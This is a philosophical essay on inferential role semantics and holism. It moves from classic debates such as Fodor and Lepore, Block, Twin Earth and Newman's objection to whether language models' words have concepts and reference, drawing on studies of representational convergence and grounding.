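The simplest way to limit the inferences that count is to treat a few of them as a core. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical theory, the core is a definition. BACHELOR, for example, consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. The zoologist and the child could then share a concept if both had its definition. But people have found convincing definitions for few concepts, and the inferences that look definitional are often too few to identify a concept. Block (1993) points out in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* that "Cats are grown-up kittens" has an exact counterpart in "Dogs are grown-up puppies". Adding "Cats are feline" and "Dogs are canine" separates the two concepts only if something analytic distinguishes felines from canines. We could add the typical look of a dog to the core, but Block thinks it would then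 be hard to justify leaving out the inference from "dog" to "barks".

Williamson's cases suggest a more flexible core, in which no single inference is required. Suppose that ten inferences matter for BIRD, and that two people share the concept if they agree about at least eight. Ann accepts all ten. Ben rejects the first two, so he agrees with Ann about eight and shares her concept. Carla rejects the first four, so she agrees with Ben about eight and shares his. But Carla agrees with Ann about only six, so her concept differs from Ann's even though both are the same as Ben's. This is impossible if "same" means identical. We can avoid the problem by requiring everyone to accept at least eight of the ten inferences on one fixed list. Carla then lacks the concept, and everyone who has it has the same one. But we still have to explain what puts an inference on the list, which was the original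 problem.

Dummett also tried to limit holism, by dividing language into clusters. The meanings of "mother", "father" and "child" depend on one another, and the colour words form another such cluster, but the clusters do not all merge into one. Two people who draw different inferences about birds would therefore not differ in what they mean by every other word. Murzi and Steinberger give the example of "measurable cardinal", a term for a certain kind of enormous infinite number. Someone's understanding of it should not depend on whether she would infer from "Puck is a cat" that Puck is an animal. However, the zoologist and the child differ within the cluster that includes "bird", so Dummett still needs to say which differences inside a cluster matter.

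A third possibility is to look for the core in a community instead of in each thinker. If the child is disposed to let better-informed people correct her about penguins, the experts' inferences determine what she means by "bird" on this view. Murzi and Steinberger say the same of an ordinary speaker who uses a word oddly but defers to experts, and that a speaker who stubbornly refuses correction has a concept of his own. This view fits our ordinary judgement about the child well. It works less well for the experts, because when they disagree, nobody better informed can settle what they mean. It also makes the child's concept depend on other people's inferences, so the roles that explain her own behaviour no longer individuate her concept.

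### Similarity in place of identity

Harman and Block have each suggested that people do not need to share exactly the same concepts. It may be enough that the zoologist's BIRD has a similar role to the child's. This fits how we often talk about understanding, as a matter of degree, and it removes the need for a sharp boundary around the inferences that determine a concept.

Fodor objected that explaining the similarity of concepts by shared beliefs is circular. Suppose you and I have similar concepts of George Washington because we share many beliefs about him, for instance that he was a president. To share that belief, we must both have the concept PRESIDENT. If our concepts of a president are identical, then some concepts are identical after all. If they are merely similar, we must explain that similarity too, and appealing to our shared beliefs about presidents raises the same question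 again.

*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) argues that similarity would be of little use even if we could define it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. Someone who wants a diamond will not pay the same for an imitation, however close, so an explanation of her behaviour has to mention diamonds, not things like diamonds. Similarity is also not transitive. A cat is like a leopard in being feline, and a leopard is like an explosion in being dangerous, but a cat is not much like an explosion.

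These examples are effective against a theory on which similar concepts may refer to different things, but less so against one that explains truth by what concepts refer to and uses similar roles only to explain why people reason and behave in similar ways. The zoologist and the child may both refer to all birds and nothing else, even though their inferences about birds are only roughly alike.

Paul Churchland compared the mind's representations to points in a space with many dimensions, and proposed to measure similarity of content by the distance between them. In his simplified example, the dimensions stand for features of faces, such as nose width, and closer points represent faces that look more alike. Fodor and Lepore reply that distances across two minds make sense only if the minds have the same dimensions. If you place Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, and I have never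 heard of Guadalajara, your space has a dimension that mine lacks, and Churchland's geometry doesn't determine how much this matters. The proposal also needs an account of what each dimension represents. If one dimension represents redness because red things cause activity along it, it is unclear why dogs could not give the concept DOG its content in the same way, without any space.

### Matching concepts by their distances

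To compare two systems without giving them common dimensions, we can measure the distances between concepts inside each system and then compare the two patterns of distances. Suppose one thinker has the concepts DOG, CAT and CAR, and the numbers below represent how different she takes each kind of thing to be from the others.

| | DOG | CAT | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| CAT | 2 | 0 | 8 |
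| CAR | 9 | 8 | 0 |

A second thinker has three concepts that we know only as X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Y | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 9 | 3 | 0 |

There are six ways to pair the concepts. For each, we can add up the differences between corresponding distances. If we pair DOG with Z, CAT with Y and CAR with X, for example, we compare the distance from DOG to CAT, which is 2, with the distance from Z to Y, which is 3. These differ by 1. The other two pairs of distances differ by 0 and 1, so the total is 2.

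| DOG | CAT | CAR | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | 2 |
| Y | Z | X | 4 |
| X | Y | Z | 10 |
| Y | X | Z | 12 |
| X | Z | Y | 14 |
| Z | X | Y | 14 |

The first line is the best match, although the two thinkers agree exactly only on the distance between dogs and cars. Each distance is between two concepts of the same thinker, so the calculation doesn't assume that the two thinkers share any belief or concept. This answers Fodor's charge of circularity.

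Now suppose that for the first thinker, DOG and CAT are each 8 from CAR and 2 from each other. The second thinker's Y and Z are likewise each 8 from X and 2 apart. CAR must be X, but DOG could be either Y or Z with a total difference of 0, so the distances don't determine which. BIRD and FISH could be swapped in a network of inferences for the same reason. If both thinkers also have WOLF, and it is closer to DOG than to CAT, only one matching fits. But if they have LION as well, and it is related to CAT exactly as WOLF is to DOG, we can swap DOG with CAT and WOLF with LION together, and the matching is ambiguous again.

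Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, describe an algorithm that finds such matches without trying every pairing, of which fifteen concepts have more than a trillion. It gives each possible pairing a strength between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5, and then adjusts the strengths again and again. A pairing gains support when the two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that also seem to match. In a simplified notation, the support for pairing q with x is

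support(q, x) = Σ [ e^(−|d(q, r) − d(x, y)|) × strength(r, y) ] / (n − 1),

where n is the number of concepts in each system, d is a distance within a system, and the sum runs over every other concept r in q's system and y in x's. The exponential equals 1 when two distances are the same and shrinks as they diverge. With the tables above and every strength at 0.5, CAR gets support of about 0.47 for X, 0.34 for Z and 0.13 for Y. Rival pairings also inhibit one another, so as CAR and X grow stronger together, CAR and Z grow weaker, and the emerging match gives the algorithm more to go on in placing DOG and CAT.

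To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points, each representing a concept, at random in a two-dimensional space, then copied them and shifted each copy slightly to add noise. They gave the algorithm only the distances within each set and ran it a thousand times for each combination of size and noise. With noise of 0.3 per cent, it matched every point correctly in less than half the runs with three points, 74 per cent with five, and 92 per cent with fifteen. More concepts made the task easier because each had more relations to identify it. The algorithm also tended to find either all the matches or none.

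Goldstone and Rogosky distinguish this kind of correspondence from similarity. John's ALLIGATOR may be very similar to Joan's CROCODILE, but the two don't correspond if his CROCODILE better fits the place of hers in her system. Unlike similarity alone, correspondence gives us a reason to say which of John's beliefs disagrees with which of Joan's. The distortions in the test were small, though, and with noise of 0.6 per cent the algorithm matched all fifteen points only 17 per cent of the time. That is still far better than chance, but a zoologist's concepts probably differ from a child's by much more than the test's distortions. Goldstone and Rogosky found that even a little outside evidence about which concepts match, such as a shared label, combined very effectively with the internal distances.

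A correspondence also does not show that two concepts have the same content. If X, Y and Z stood for three towns, with distances of 7, 9 and 3 kilometres between them, the best match would still pair CAR with one of the towns. A larger network would make such a coincidence much less likely. But a whole pattern can still be reinterpreted in this way, so the match alone cannot determine what either system is about.

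### Do separately trained networks converge?

Researchers can try this comparison on neural networks that have learned for themselves. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, gave the same inputs to two networks and recorded the activations in each. They measured the distance between every two activations within a network, then calculated how closely the two networks' distances correlated. By the same measure, the best match between DOG, CAT and CAR and the unlabelled concepts has a correlation of 0.98, and the next best has 0.89. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained to sort the same colours arrived at similar patterns of distance, even when they had different numbers of artificial neurons and received the colours in different codes.

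Churchland took this as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied that he had confused a space whose dimensions are neurons with one whose dimensions are features, such as the width of a nose. Two brains, they argued, could be in similar activation states without representing similar things. They are right that Churchland needs an argument linking similar activations to similar content. A role theorist can supply part of it, because she holds that the relations among states help to determine their content. But she would also have to show that the network uses the distances between activations when it moves from one state to another, since a distance alone is not an inference.

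Laakso and Cottrell's networks were tiny and learned the same task. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on a common way of representing the world. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how much a picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was greater for better language models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

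In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested something closer to Goldstone and Rogosky's problem. They trained a system to translate one model's numerical representations of texts into another's without ever showing it the same text in both forms. The translations were often close to the representations the second model would have produced. So for models that learned from broadly similar human writing, the pattern among a model's representations seems irregular enough to rule out most wrong matches, as the role theorist would hope. This is the strongest evidence so far that separate learners can end up with corresponding concepts, though models with such similar training are hardly independent.

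In early 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that making networks larger can inflate common similarity scores even when the networks have not become more alike in any important way. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. For the role theorist, this supports the claim that two models both put robins near wrens, but not the claim that they arrange birds, cars and numbers in the same overall pattern.

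Two systems' distances can also match well for the wrong reason. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers may draw mistaken conclusions about how a system works from such a match. For example, one network might recognise animals by shape and another by the texture of their coats. Shape and texture vary together in pictures of ordinary animals, so the two networks' distances will agree on those pictures. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin would distinguish the two networks. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticises the glut of competing measures and calls on researchers to agree on some core principles. Without such principles, whether two networks count as having similar concepts depends partly on the measure.

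Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) argue in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* that language models inherit a holistic conception of meaning, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words in the model. The usual objection is that adding any text would then change the meaning of every word. Grindrod and colleagues reply by distinguishing a change in the position of the point that represents a word from a change in its distances to other points. If every point moves but the distances stay the same, communication should not be affected. This answers one exaggerated form of the objection, but leaves open how much the distances can change before two speakers, or two models, stop meaning the same thing.

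### Dangerous brown cows

Fodor and Lepore's other main objection concerns how a single thinker combines concepts. Someone who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow" the first time she hears it, and someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are arranged. This property is called compositionality.

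Inferential roles do not seem to be compositional. Suppose a farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous, but does not believe this of cows or brown things in general. The role of "brown cow" for her includes the inference to "dangerous", and it is hard to see how that inference could come from the role of "brown" or "cow". So if meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, meanings are not inferential roles.

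The argument also applies to roles defined by degrees of belief, as Field's are. Two farms might each have 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows counted in both groups. On the first farm, nine of the brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is. On the second, the only dangerous things are nine white cows and nine brown dogs. On either farm, a farmer who knew these facts would be 0.9% confident that a randomly chosen cow is dangerous, and equally confident about a randomly chosen brown thing. For a randomly chosen brown cow, the farmer's confidence would be 90% on the first farm and zero on the second.

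| | First farm | Second farm |
|---|---|---|
| a cow is dangerous | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| a brown thing is dangerous | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| a brown cow is dangerous | 0.9 | 0 |

The first two lines are the same for both farms, so they cannot determine the third.

A role theorist could answer that only analytic inferences belong to a role. The inference from "brown cow" to "animal" would then belong because it follows from the meaning of "cow", while the inference to "dangerous" would not, because it depends on facts about the world. But this answer needs the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims: meaning is inferential role, meaning is compositional, and there is no analytic-synthetic distinction. They regard compositionality as beyond dispute. They accept that "brown cow" analytically implies "brown",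 since the word is part of the phrase, but this does not distinguish the inference to "animal" from the inference to "dangerous". They also don't think that degrees of analyticity would help, because compositionality would then come in degrees too, and a speaker would only "sort of" understand a new sentence.

Block replies that the inference to "dangerous" can come from the words if we count everything in their roles. The first farmer's role for "cow" includes the inference to "dangerous if brown". Field defines a role by how confident someone is in a sentence on every supposition, not just by a single number. On the supposition that a certain cow is brown, the first farmer's confidence that it is dangerous is 0.9 and the second farmer's is 0. Their roles for "cow" therefore already differ, and this difference accounts for the third line.

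This meets the objection as Fodor and Lepore state it, but it makes compositionality too easy. If the role of "cow" already covers every sentence in which the word occurs, it already includes the role of each of those sentences, and the speaker never has to work anything out. Block accepts that his proposal does not explain how people understand new phrases, and says that this requires a separate theory of how the mind represents and combines word meanings.

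McCullagh (2003), in *Do inferential roles compose?*, offers a version that a finite mind could use. He adds a limited rule to the role of "brown" that permits the inference to "dangerous" only when the thing is also a cow. A person stores finitely many beliefs of this kind, so she needs finitely many such rules, and ordinary inference supplies the rest. McCullagh points out that nearly all inferences between words have limits, which makes the rule less contrived than it looks. For example, we can infer "John's suit is coloured" from "John's suit is brown", but not "Nothing in Gerald's room is coloured" from "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown". He adds that anyone who has "if" and "and" does not need the special rule, because she can believe that if something is brown and a cow then it is dangerous, and reason from that belief.

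McCullagh's reply seems to refute the claim that the inference cannot come from the parts. But nothing determines whether the rule belongs to "brown" or "cow", since adding it to either gives the same inferences. This matters if we want to know which of the farmer's two concepts differs from her neighbour's, but not if we only want to predict what she will infer.

Both replies therefore make the farmer's beliefs about brown cows part of the roles of her words, so the same words have different roles for her neighbour, who thinks brown cows are harmless. Fodor and Lepore object that this would make "Brown cows are dangerous" true for her simply because of what she means by it, which they think is preposterous. Block answers that an inference can be part of a role without being analytic. On his two-factor theory, the role inside her head is neither true nor false until something connects it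 to the world, so the role alone cannot make a sentence true.

Block can use the same theory to explain disagreement. If someone asserts that toads cause warts and later denies it, the role of "toad" in her thinking has changed. But she is still denying what she once asserted, because we compare the two claims by what would make them true, not by their roles. The roles help explain other things, such as why she used to wear gloves to pick up toads. Similarly, the zoologist and the child can disagree about penguins even though no inference is common to everyone who has BIRD, as long as something besides their inferences connects them both to birds.

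## What inference leaves open about reference

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a case in which two people draw exactly the same inferences with the word "water" but are thinking about different substances. Both expect it to quench thirst, fill lakes and freeze in winter. If a concept is an inferential role, they have the same concept despite this difference.

### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like H2O, has a different chemical composition, abbreviated as XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart, Twin Oscar, make the same inferences with "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ. If a spaceship brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be mistaken,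 though he could not find this out.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject the possible reply that "water" came to mean H2O only when chemists discovered its composition, because the chemists discovered what water was and did not give the word a new meaning. Oscar and Twin Oscar cannot be exact duplicates, since Oscar's body is mostly water, but this does not help a role theorist because the difference does not affect what either of them infers.

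### Three animals, reshuffled

A second argument involves only one planet. Its example is a world that contains just a robin called Rob, a penguin called Pen and a trout called Tess. The robin flies, the penguin eats the trout, and a thinker has symbols for all of this. The middle column of the table shows what her symbols ordinarily refer to. The last column is the same, except that the penguin replaces the robin, the trout replaces the penguin, and the robin replaces the trout.

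| Symbol | Ordinary reference | Reshuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROB | the robin | the penguin |
| PEN | the penguin | the trout |
| TESS | the trout | the robin |
| BIRD | the robin and the penguin | the penguin and the trout |
| FISH | the trout | the robin |
| FLIES | the robin | the penguin |
| EATS | the penguin, paired with the trout | the trout, paired with the robin |

"Rob flies" is ordinarily true because the robin is among the things FLIES refers to. It is still true after the reshuffle because ROB and FLIES now both refer to the penguin. "Every bird flies" is false before the reshuffle because of the penguin, and false afterward because of the trout. "Pen eats a fish" is true both times.

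The same holds for every sentence she can form. If p is the reshuffle, a is an animal and F is a group of animals, then

p(a) is in p(F) if and only if a is in F.

So the simple sentences keep their truth values. "And" and "not" depend only on those values, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three animals, so the complex sentences keep theirs. An inference that never led from truth to falsehood still never does. The thinker's dispositions also stay the same, since nothing in her head has changed. Putnam published an argument of this kind in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) and extended it to truth in merely possible situations by choosing a suitable reshuffle for each one.

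This problem is worse for the role theorist than the swap of BIRD with FISH. Further connections could rule out that swap, but here every symbol already has a different role. An irregular network lets us tell the symbols apart, but it doesn't determine what any of them stands for. The thinker can't fix this by adding that FLIES refers to things that fly, because that is one more sentence, and we can reinterpret "refers" along with the rest.

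The mathematician Max Newman had found a related difficulty in 1928, in Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure. Three spoons, for example, can have the structure of the three animals. We call two of them the first group and the third one the second group, pick one spoon from the first group to be the "flier", and pair the other with the third spoon. If any group counts as a property and any list of pairs as a relation, then saying that the world has this structure means little more than that it contains three things. Definitions by the method of Ramsey and Lewis avoid this problem only if some old terms, such as "cart" and "spring", already have a fixed reference.

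Lewis responded in 1984 that some groups are more natural than others. Birds form a natural kind, for example, but a group containing just a penguin and a trout does not. He held that a correct interpretation favours natural kinds, which would exclude the last column of the table. But the naturalness of a kind is a fact about the world that the thinker's inferences do not determine, and it does not settle the Twin Earth case if H2O and XYZ are equally natural.

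In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers lists the ease of permuting contents among the reasons attempts to explain content stalled in the mid-1990s. Inference relates mental states to one another, so it is not obvious how any amount of it could determine what a mental state refers to in the world. Chalmers therefore divides concepts into two tiers. A small first tier, which might include concepts of colour and space, gets its reference from something other than inference. The remaining concepts get their reference from their inferential relations to the first tier.

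In the example of the three animals, suppose that perception ties FLIES to things that fly. The robin must then stay where it is, and the only reshuffle left swaps the penguin with the trout. If perception also ties EATS to eating, that swap fails too, because the penguin is the one that eats, and everything else in the table has its ordinary reference. The same approach deals with Twin Earth. Roughly, the role of "water" picks out the main clear, drinkable liquid in the thinker's surroundings, which is H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his twin.

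The drawback is that inference no longer explains the first tier. Chalmers suspects that its concepts depend on direct acquaintance with qualities in experience, and he doubts that anyone can explain this acquaintance in simpler terms. If he is right, a language model without experience has no such concepts. A causal or teleological theory of the first tier would leave open whether such a model has them.

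### Two factors, or one longer role

Two-factor theorists accept that the role inside the head does not determine reference, so they add a second, external component that does. In Block's examples, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor, because they are about the same man, but different internal factors. "Water is more greenish than bluish" has the same internal factor for Oscar and Twin Oscar but a different external one. Similarly, two people who say "I am ill" use "I" by the same rule, that it refers to the speaker, but they refer to different people.

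Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that nothing in the theory rules this out, and that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions can ask which combinations are possible. This is a fair defence against the charge that two-factor theories have a special problem, but it leaves the question unanswered. The question is pressing because the reshuffled animals show that the internal factor alone is compatible with very odd assignments of reference. A two-factor theorist needs a complete theory of reference from somewhere else.

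The theory at least lets us ask about a language model's two factors separately. Block mentions Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood. Her evidence that water tastes great was unlike a sighted person's, yet the two can mean the same thing by the words if their concepts refer to the same stuff. The role of "water" in a model also differs from its role in us, since the model lacks thirst and taste. Neither this difference nor a close match between the roles would establish whether the model's word refers to water.

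Harman's theory has only one factor, so it avoids the problem of joining two. His roles extend to the objects that people perceive and act on, so Oscar's concept and his twin's differ because Oscar interacts with H2O and his twin with XYZ. However, a role that includes these objects also includes the ones people misidentify. Block's example is someone who mistakes coyotes for dogs. If her concept DOG is connected with both, Harman must say which connections are correct, and this is the disjunction problem that causal theorists already faced.

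A model that takes in and produces only text has no direct contact with water. It is connected to water only through people who drank it and wrote about it. Harman's theory doesn't settle whether such an indirect connection is part of the model's role, and the answer depends partly on where one chooses to draw the boundary. The remaining repairs are more specific about what the connection through other people must be like.

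### Borrowing reference from a community

In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists for years. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that differs only in using "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There his belief would be true, but it would not be about arthritis.

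Putnam had made a similar point about trees. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech, because he uses "beech" for whatever the experts call by that name. Chalmers tries to keep such cases within an inferential theory. He suggests that the patient is disposed to infer from "x has arthritis" that x has the disease called "arthritis" in his community, and that this inference picks out the right disease. But this works only because other people's uses of the word already have a reference, and if everyone in the community deferred to someone else, the word would refer to nothing.

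Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. They compare two cases of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In the first, ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence. In the second, a student named Luke texts it to someone, and his only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from one mistaken article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Although Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, his word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

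A model trained on the same article also got the word from those people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words models receive have a history, which can determine reference even if the word's user knows nothing about it. This is their reply to the usual objection that models receive only the forms of words, and that form does not determine reference. They conclude that reference depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, not on whether it has touched or tasted anything. They do not claim to have shown that models do belong. If membership requires drawing roughly the inferences that other members draw, models are well placed, since they learn connections between words better than anything else.

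Membership may also require an intention to use words as others do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think it requires at least that. Their example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat there, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see the cricket bat and takes her to mean it, yet what she said seems false, because she meant the animal. If she merely repeats a remark she overheard, without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, the speaker's intention determines what "bat" means. So deference still depends on an intention, though it is someone else's. They extend the point to every word, since any string of sounds has different meanings in endless possible languages. In their view, language models have no suitable intentions, so their outputs mean nothing.

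The argument identifies a real gap in the appeal to history. The history of "bat" leads back both to animals and to sports equipment, so something has to select one of them on each occasion, though that may not require a full-blown intention. If a model's activations at the word "bat" make a continuation about wings more likely than one about cricket, they affect what follows in much the same way as Sita's intention does. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to conform to the community would be enough, like the one we attribute to a small child who has never thought about reference. They leave open whether models have such an intention, and warn against requiring more of models than of children.

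### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for a connection with the world in the model's internal states. They set aside several things called "grounding", such as linking a word to other words or to images stored in the same system, which only links one representation to another. For a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and a history of learning or selection must have given it the function of doing so.

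They think text can provide the information. Few people have been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model is one more link in that chain of testimony. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees an obstacle in the fact that people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. Testimony can carry information without such a correlation, but a theorist who relies on testimony must then explain what "information" means.

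The condition about function is harder to meet. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to predict the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has still correctly predicted what people write. If its only function is prediction, it has made no mistake. But developers usually go on to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and they ask the raters to reward truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true answers. By that standard, "Warsaw" is an error, so the model's internal state can misrepresent Poland, which it could not do without representing Poland.

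*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes this step on the basis of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function. On this view, pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and later training redirects them towards what people believe rather than the facts. The Polish case supports this, because raters who had not heard the news would have rewarded "Warsaw". But the objection may apply too widely. A teacher's marks also reward a pupil for agreeing with the teacher, yet the pupil's answers in a geography test are about Poland. The objection is also weaker when no one's opinion decides the reward. When developers train a model to write programs, an automatic test checks whether each program runs, and a program may fail even if everyone expected it to work.

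In a later post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, because tracking it helps the model predict. They also raise the possibility that a model's states have alien contents, because training may select for features of the world that are useful for prediction or reward but match no human concept.

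This repair makes content depend on the past. If a network's random starting weights happened by chance to equal those of a finished model, the network would draw the same inferences and give the same answers, but its states would have no functions and so no content. Some philosophers accept this kind of result about people too. But it is a large concession for anyone who wanted the inferential role to explain content.

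### What text preserves of colour and space

Colour is a good test of how much of the world's structure a model can pick up from text. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared activations for colour words in three early language models, including BERT, with CIELAB, a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Williams reports that they found a modest but statistically significant correspondence. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the models had never received an image.

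Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes, which state how much red, green and blue light makes up a colour (pure red is 255, 0, 0), and asked for the codes of other colour words. It did well. It also learned to use "left" and "north" in small grids of text characters, even when they had rotated the whole grid. The examples in the prompt play the same part as the fixed points in the world of three animals. The model's pattern of colours or directions could face any way round until a few examples fix it, and the rest follows. But the examples are also symbols, and people supply the link between an RGB code and a colour.

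Later studies found more of the same structure, and also its limits. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked several GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours were, and recovered the colour wheel from the answers. But they identified the colours by numerical codes, whose digits give some clue to similarity. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' and people's ratings of more than four thousand words. The models agreed with people best on features that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on features related to bodily action. Gurnee and Tegmark could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from activations in the model Llama 2.

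Newman's argument shows why a correspondence is not enough for reference. Matching structures are easy to find, such as the towns whose distances resembled those between DOG, CAT and CAR. Williams argues that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions. First, later processing must respond to the internal relations. Neurons' shades of colour might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the match must help to explain why the system succeeds. Distances in a frog's brain might match those among some remote asteroids, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

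Merullo and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for the first condition. They found a list of numbers that a model added to its activations to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same numbers while the model was processing "China", it tended to answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this addition is at best part of the mechanism.

The second condition is harder to test, because text has a structure of its own. A model might match the relations between colours merely because it matches the way people use colour words, which matches the colours. Williams proposes looking for cases where the pattern of word use differs from the structure of the things described. For example, writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the geography or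 the word use more closely, and see which change improves its performance. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested only the geography. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's true coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. They did not try the corresponding change for word use. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. The colour studies included neither test, so they show that there is a correspondence a model could use, but not that any model uses it.

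### Images, robots and tools

Training a model on images as well as text connects the word "robin" with the look of robins, though this may not settle what the word refers to. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training came closer to people on visual features. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* examines how such connections arise. The researchers presented the same idea in two forms, one as part of an environment and one as a word, and found that ordinary training could link the two, both in text and in dialogues with images.

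Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a system needs images to refer, or that having them is enough. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people ever see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. This network would richly connect words with sights and movements, but it would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world, as a language model does with text. Without the right history, its states might represent only patterns in the recordings.

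Images reduce the number of acceptable reinterpretations if the causal link between a robin and a photograph of it counts towards reference. Otherwise, pixels are just more symbols to reinterpret. Even if the link counts, photographs of H2O and XYZ look alike, so the appearance of the images would not determine which liquid the words of a model in Twin Oscar's position referred to. That would depend on which liquid was in front of the camera.

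Action gives a system results from its own output, which recordings do not. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands is not enough by itself, because the model's states stay the same. They find recent systems that learn from images, language and the robot's own movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more promising. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular change in the world.

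Agents that use software tools are in between. When an agent deletes a file, it affects that file and not a perfect copy on another computer, and it gets an error message if the file was not there. On Harman's view, this is already a role that reaches an object. On a theory of learned functions, the answer depends on whether such results helped shape the weights during training. It is also unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system of model, memory and tools.

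### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers what he calls a semi-formal proof that no language model can connect its words with definite concepts. He represents a language as a one-to-one pairing between a set of concepts, K, and a set of words, W. A table of probabilities, P, gives the chance of each word in each context. A person learns all of these, but a model is given W and learns only P.

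Nissani then imagines a second community whose world is so different that it shares no concept with the first. Its set of concepts, K′, could be the same size as K, and its table of probabilities could be at least approximately the same. Its vocabulary could also be the same, since the choice of words is arbitrary. A model trained on text from the first community would therefore fit the second equally well. Nothing in the model would determine whether a word means a concept in K or one in K′. Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from all concepts and have no meaning for it.

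He defends the second community with the maxim that whatever exists is possible, but this defense is weaker than he suggests. The existence of K and P shows that some community can have such a table, but not that a community with entirely different concepts can have the same one. A real language's table is very irregular and reflects what its speakers talk about. Permutation is a better argument for a rival interpretation because it works however irregular the language is. However, the rival concepts may be ones that no community would ever use.

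If the second community is possible anyway, P alone does not determine what the words refer to. Newman and Putnam would have agreed, and so would anyone who adopts one of the repairs, because each repair adds something to P. But Nissani also needs the claim that a model's words refer to nothing unless the model can work out which community they came from. Oscar could not have worked out whether he lived on Earth or Twin Earth, yet his word "water" still referred to water. If deference is enough for reference, the model's words refer to members of K because speakers with those concepts wrote the text. If reference depends on learned functions, what the words refer to depends on which world's facts determined the rewards in training, and Nissani's model has been trained only on prediction.

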